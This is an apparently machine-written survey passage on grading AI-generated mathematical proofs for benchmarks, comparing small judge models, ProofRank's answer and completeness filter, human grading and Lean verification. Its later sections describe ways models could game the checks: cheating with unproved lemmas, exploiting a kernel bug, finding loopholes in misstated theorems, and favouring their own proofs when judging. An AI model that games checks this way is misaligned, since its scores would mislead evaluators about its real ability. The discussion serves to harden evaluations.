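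The improvement also carried over to other collections, but the scores there were less impressive. On ProofBench, the largest version's score rose from 56.9% to 69.4%. With a pass mark of 6, a judge that failed every proof in the full collection would score 78%, so Yang and colleagues' best judge did worse than that unless they used a different pass mark or selection of proofs.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, replaced human verdicts with mechanical checks. A Claude model wrote each proof as a series of sentences, each paired with a formal step in Lean, and the result of Lean's check on each step became the label for its sentence. A second model call tried to separate mathematical errors from mistakes in the Lean code. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. The judge trained on them reads only the prose.

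In training, 70% of the reward depended on labelling the steps correctly and 30% on the overall verdict, so a judge that rejected a flawed proof at the wrong step earned only part of the reward. The method raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-4B on IMO-GradingBench from 53.8% to 66.4%, and to 71.8% after a longer run with more data. Four frontier models scored between 80.7% and 85.4%. After training to solve problems instead of judge proofs, the same Qwen model scored 52.4%, which is more evidence that solving and judging are distinct skills.

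The labels are less reliable than the use of Lean suggests, because a valid sentence can be paired with a formal step that fails. Claude Opus 5 checked 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and considered 13 in each class valid. Training on such labels could teach a judge to reject valid steps.

### Favouritism after the repairs

None of these studies reports how often a judge with better prompts or training accepts correct proofs and how often it accepts flawed ones, broken down by generator, so they provide no direct evidence that either change reduces favouritism. Dekoninck and colleagues' table of accuracy by generator covers only untrained judges. The closest evidence is discouraging, since Petrov and colleagues rejected the trained judge OPC-R1-8B, along with other small judges, for use in ProofRank as inaccurate or biased.

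Greater accuracy limits how much a judge can favour one generator over another. When Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, the sum of its two error rates fell from 49% to about 30%. But voting mainly removes random errors, which affect all generators in much the same way. If the judge consistently misses one generator's mistakes, voting will not remove that bias.

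Training could even create favouritism by rewarding a judge for recognising the style of generators whose proofs are usually correct. In Yang and colleagues' data, the share of proofs labelled correct was 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 74% for GPT-5 mini, 65% for DeepSeek-R1 and 42% for DeepSeek-V3.1. These differences partly reflect the tasks, since Gemini only reworded existing solutions, but training could still teach a judge to rely on them. Three of these models also supplied the verdicts used as labels, so any leniency they shared towards their own proofs could have entered the training data. The human checks on each combination would have caught only large biases.

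Yang and colleagues tested whether style affects the verdicts by preparing versions of their test proofs in the style of a mathematics forum, a textbook and a research article. The trained 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy fell from 76.8% on the original proofs to 58.2% on the forum versions, 68.5% on the textbook versions and 67.5% on the article versions. The untrained model's accuracy fell by similar amounts, so training neither caused nor removed this sensitivity. Some of the drop may come from errors introduced in the rewriting.

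All the flawed proofs in LeanPRM's training data came from Claude models, so the judge may have learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes better than those of other models. That would put Claude at a disadvantage on a benchmark. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that the range of errors may be too narrow, but they don't test whether the judge scores Claude's proofs differently.

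## What benchmark makers use instead of a small judge

A benchmark maker who doesn't trust a small judge with full proofs can give it an easier task, have people do the grading, or ask for proofs that a computer can check. ProofRank takes the first approach.

### ProofRank's rejection of small judges

Petrov and colleagues first considered building ProofRank from problems that ask only for a proof. They thought frontier judges were accurate enough but too expensive, so they tried OPC-R1-8B, xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-OSS-120B. They found these judges "either insufficiently accurate or significantly biased in favor of certain models over others" and abandoned the plan.

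They published no figures for the bias and don't say which generators benefited or how many proofs they used, so nobody can use their finding to correct a score. The finding still deserves some weight because they are experienced. Three of the four authors had helped to create OPC-R1-8B, so they had no obvious reason to judge it harshly, and a cheap judge that worked would have saved them a lot of effort.

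Their account can't establish that GPT-OSS-120B in particular favours any model, but bias may have been the main objection to using it as a judge. When it checked only the reasoning in 200 solutions to problems with known answers, it agreed with the frontier model GPT-5.4 on 88.0% of them. That level of agreement doesn't obviously make it too inaccurate for a benchmark, though the proofs in the abandoned plan may have been harder to grade.

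### An answer check followed by a completeness check

ProofRank now uses 382 competition problems with known final answers, but still requires a full proof of each. One problem is to find the largest number of rooks that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 board so that no rook attacks four others. The answer is 8,096, the number of squares along the edge of the board.

GPT-OSS-120B checks each solution in two steps:

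1. It compares the final answer with the known one. A solution that ends with any number other than 8,096 fails.
2. It checks that the solution is complete, which means that every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. A solution that fills the edge with rooks and announces 8,096 should fail here, because it hasn't shown that no other arrangement holds more.

To test this filter, Petrov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the full proofs in 200 randomly chosen solutions. GPT-5.4 and the filter disagreed on 17, which the researchers checked by hand. They sided with the filter on 4 and with GPT-5.4 on 13, which gives the filter an accuracy of 93.5%. In 10 of its 13 errors, the filter passed a solution that left out an important step. It was too strict in the other 3. Two of those solutions reused an argument by analogy, which is legitimate, and the third correctly pointed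 out a mistake in the problem's wording.

The true accuracy is probably lower than 93.5%, because nobody checked the 183 solutions on which the filter and GPT-5.4 agreed. If both passed the same flawed proof, their verdicts were counted as correct. By the same method, GPT-5.4 made only 4 mistakes in 200, and this 98% accuracy is well above what frontier judges achieve on full proofs in other studies. If GPT-5.4 actually made 10 mistakes, the other 6 were among the 183 unchecked solutions, so the filter made them too and its accuracy was 90.5%.

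The completeness check has the harder task and still passes a fair number of flawed proofs. The answer check alone agreed with GPT-5.4 on 73.0% of the solutions, so as many as 54 probably had the right answer but reasoning that GPT-5.4 rejected. The filter passed 10 flawed solutions, roughly one in five of those 54. GPT-OSS-120B accepted flawed proofs at a similar rate in Grayzel's tests when given a reference solution.

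The answer check helps because it removes many flawed proofs before the small judge can wrongly accept them. Suppose two generators each get 80% of the answers right. Of those correct answers, 8% come with an invalid proof for the first generator and 40.5% for the second, the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in the Open Proof Corpus. Their true scores are 73.6% and 47.6%, but an answer check alone would give both 80%. If the completeness check then passes every valid proof and a fifth of the invalid ones, the generators score about 75% and 54%, which keeps the order and most of the gap.

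Favouritism could still affect close results. Petrov and colleagues don't break down the filter's errors by generator, and GPT-OSS-120B is one of the 13 models in the main ranking, so it grades its own solutions. Several models have nearly the same accuracy, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 72.0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 71.2%, and a handful of wrong verdicts could reverse their order. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol at 93.4% and Qwen3.5-397B at 29.3% is too large for such errors to reverse.

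Using GPT-5.4 for all the checks would have cost about $4,800, or more than $12,000 with the additional experiments. The project's budget for paid model access was roughly $5,000. A panel of three frontier judges, like the one for the 2026 USAMO, would have cost several times as much as a single judge. GPT-OSS-120B ran the main batch of checks in under an hour on hardware the researchers already had.

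A small judge therefore still decides which proofs pass, though its task is easier than the one it failed at. With this design, ProofRank can't include problems without a final answer, such as the USAMO problem about the digits of n^k. Rewriting a proof problem to have an answer is sometimes possible but can introduce errors. The faulty wording that the filter missed came from a geometry problem rephrased for another benchmark. Petrov and colleagues also caution that their findings may not extend to more open-ended proofs or to research mathematics.

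### What human grading takes

Human experts can grade any proof in a subject they know, even when the problem has no final answer, but this takes a lot of organisation. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues recruited their 13 graders individually, appointed one experienced grader as coordinator and had a developer maintain a purpose-built website. The site displayed each proof without the name of the model that wrote it, along with an official solution where one existed. Hiding the name prevents graders from favouring a model by name, but they can still favour its style.

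Four experienced graders first graded about 300 proofs, and a second person graded about 35% of them. In this pilot, graders disagreed about how many steps a correct proof may omit, so the team rewrote its instructions to settle the question. Later the coordinator reviewed disagreements and talked to graders whose verdicts often differed from others'. But clearer instructions couldn't stop graders from overlooking errors.

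The 13 graders needed four weeks for 5,062 proofs, or nearly 100 proofs per grader per week. At that pace, a benchmark with 8,000 proofs would take the same team more than six weeks. Grading university mathematics takes longer. The experts in *QEDBENCH* spent about 45 minutes per proof, partly because more than one expert graded many of them. Grading 8,000 proofs that way would take about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person.

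Such a large effort is hard to repeat whenever a company releases a model. GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out after Dekoninck and colleagues had built their corpus, so the study uses them only as judges, not as generators. DeepSeek-R1 replaced Grok 3 Mini halfway through, so the corpus has 326 proofs by DeepSeek-R1 and 1,615 by o4-mini. A fair comparison of the two has to be limited to problems that both attempted.

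Human grading can also favor some generators over others. Graders could decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted. Skipping such proofs makes sense when collecting reliable labels, but in a ranking it would help a model whose worst proofs are also its most confusing. A benchmark maker can avoid this by passing skipped proofs to another grader or counting them as failures.

Experts overlook errors even in proofs that matter far more to them than a benchmark. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, has a proof of about 15,000 pages by around 100 mathematicians. The company Axiom Math converted the proof into a form that a computer could check and found many small slips and 34 more serious departures from the published arguments that needed resolving, according to its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

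### Proofs that a computer can check

In a formal benchmark, the maker states each theorem in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and the generator must write its proof in the same language. A program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic. A missing case or an invalid inference makes the check fail, however convincing the proof looks. Style doesn't affect the verdict, and the same proof always gets the same verdict. This removes the usual sources of leniency, favouritism and inconsistency.

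The benchmark maker still needs to prevent a generator from cheating. Lean's editor shows a check mark beside a theorem even if the theorem depends on an unproved lemma, so the check mark isn't enough. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of stricter checks and puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones. The strictest uses a tool called comparator. The benchmark maker writes a file with the theorem's statement and a placeholder for the proof. Comparator builds the generator's submission in an isolated environment, runs the resulting proof through the kernel and confirms that it proves the statement in the maker's file rather than an easier one.

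The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of an independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The checker's developers had already fixed their bug, and the Lean team had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the kernel bug.

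This risk has since become much smaller. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and a single command runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a computer-checked proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent and that the software used to build and run con-leche works correctly. When a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians rechecked it with con-leche. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

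Checking also takes little compute. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds with eight processor threads. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, far more than a set of competition proofs would normally need. Only giant projects are hard to check. When Anthropic released 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog ran out of memory trying to check them and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

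### Whether models can write formal proofs

In 2025, a formal benchmark would have badly underestimated most models. Dekoninck and colleagues reported that Goedel-Prover-V2, the best formal prover they considered, solved less than 19% of PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid prose proofs for almost 83% of the PutnamBench problems they tested.

That gap has closed for the strongest systems. De Moura's slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* report that Axiom's system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean, and that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 88.9% on miniF2F, an older set of mostly school-level problems. Much longer proofs followed in 2026. To formalise the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. By comparison, the formal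 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and runs to some 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

These results come from specialised systems and large teams of agents, but a benchmark usually runs each model alone. It may also include small models that know a lot of mathematics but write poor Lean. A formal benchmark would score their mathematics and their Lean together. That is the right measure for someone who wants formal proofs, but it could rank models quite differently from a benchmark of prose proofs.

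Formal checking also gives no partial credit. A proof with one small gap fails just like a worthless one, so the check can't reproduce the seven-point scale of the IMO. If a system solves every Putnam problem, that competition can't show that another system is better. To separate the best provers, benchmark makers will need harder mathematics, which is also harder to state correctly.

### Whether the theorem is the intended one

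The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. On a benchmark, this mistake would barely affect the ranking, because no model could prove the statement, so all would lose the same point.

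A statement that is too easy to prove can do more damage. The Goldbach conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately replaced the exact equation in a Lean version of the conjecture with a subtraction. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so (3 + 3) − 20 = 0 is true, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the altered condition for every even number from 6 up. 3 + 3 equals only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, but all six kernels in an online version of comparator accepted the proof.

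The kernels made no error, because the faulty statement is true. But if a benchmark included that statement, models that find the loophole would have an advantage over models that attempt the real problem. If some models look for loopholes more than others, the ranking would partly measure that tendency.

*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) argues that benchmarks such as *QEDBENCH* test judges on the wrong task. Once a theorem has a faithful formal statement, Lean can check the proof automatically, so a judge is needed only to decide whether the statement is faithful. Miranda considers writing that statement the main obstacle and recommends measuring how well models do it. In June 2026, Miranda's answer to whether models could write faithful statements was "mostly no".

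For a benchmark maker, the argument is stronger than Miranda makes it. A benchmark with 200 problems needs 200 formal statements, and experts have to check each one only once. The same statements can then be used for every attempt by every model, including future ones, whereas human graders would have to read every new proof. *QEDBENCH* avoided Lean because of the work needed to prepare the problems, but that work doesn't grow with the number of proofs.

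The argument is weaker if a benchmark measures how well models write proofs for people. Students and referees need readable prose, and a formal proof can be correct but nearly impossible to follow. Such a benchmark still needs someone to judge the prose.

How hard the statements are to check depends on the mathematics. Most competition problems can be stated in a few lines using definitions already in Mathlib, which experts have reviewed. Research problems can need far more code. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions outside Mathlib, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. That author considers Axiom's proof of the statement the best evidence that it is right. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

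The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement that means something else, call it the Riemann hypothesis and prove it. Lean code that accompanies a paper may also cover only part of it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena's author counted 290 with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a benchmark maker who counted every paper with working Lean code as proved would be wrong about one time in eight.

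### Translating prose proofs into Lean

A benchmark maker could let generators write proofs in ordinary prose and have another model translate them into Lean. The generators would then not need to write Lean, but the translator could repair a flawed proof, just as a lenient judge can. In the flawed argument that n³ − n is divisible by 6, for example, it could replace the invalid step with a valid one, and Lean would accept the result.

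*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes between finding some Lean proof of a theorem and faithfully translating a particular written one. Finding some Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct. The paper reports several mismatches between written proofs and their Lean versions, including one in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. Such a mismatch doesn't invalidate the formal theorem, but grading written proofs for a benchmark requires checking the written argument itself.

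Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can correctly resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, so no automatic translator can be right about all of them. The result doesn't show how often a good translator would go wrong on olympiad proofs, which are short and use standard terms. A benchmark maker could measure that error rate on a human-graded collection.

Translation can also make a correct proof fail, if the translator can't fill in a step that any expert would accept. Generators that spell out every detail would then have an advantage. Petrov and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were about 3.5 times as long as necessary, compared with about 1.4 times for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. They note that extra detail is valuable for translation into formal language, so this method might favour Gemini for detail that makes its proofs tiresome to read.

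### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it checks | Cost | Errors that remain | Problems it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | The final answer | Very low | Right answers with invalid proofs | Those without a final answer |
| Answer and completeness checks (ProofRank) | The answer, then the reasoning | Under an hour on the researchers' own hardware | At least 13 wrong verdicts in 200, mostly too lenient | Those without a final answer |
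| Human grading | The whole argument | Four weeks for 13 graders and about 5,000 proofs | About 5% of a single grader's verdicts, probably somewhat more | Those for which no qualified grader is available |
| Formal proofs by the generator | Every step of the formal proof | Expert review of each statement, then little per proof | Misstated theorems and, rarely, bugs in the checker | Those that are hard to state formally |
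| Prose proofs translated into Lean | Every step of the translation | The same review, plus a translation of each proof | Flaws that the translator repairs and correct proofs that it can't translate | Those that are hard to state formally |

A benchmark maker can combine these methods, using ProofRank's filter for problems with final answers and Lean for those with short formal statements, provided the generators write Lean well enough. Human graders would then have fewer proofs to read and could also check a sample of the filter's verdicts. The sample should include solutions from every generator and some on which all the automatic judges agree, since judges can share errors.
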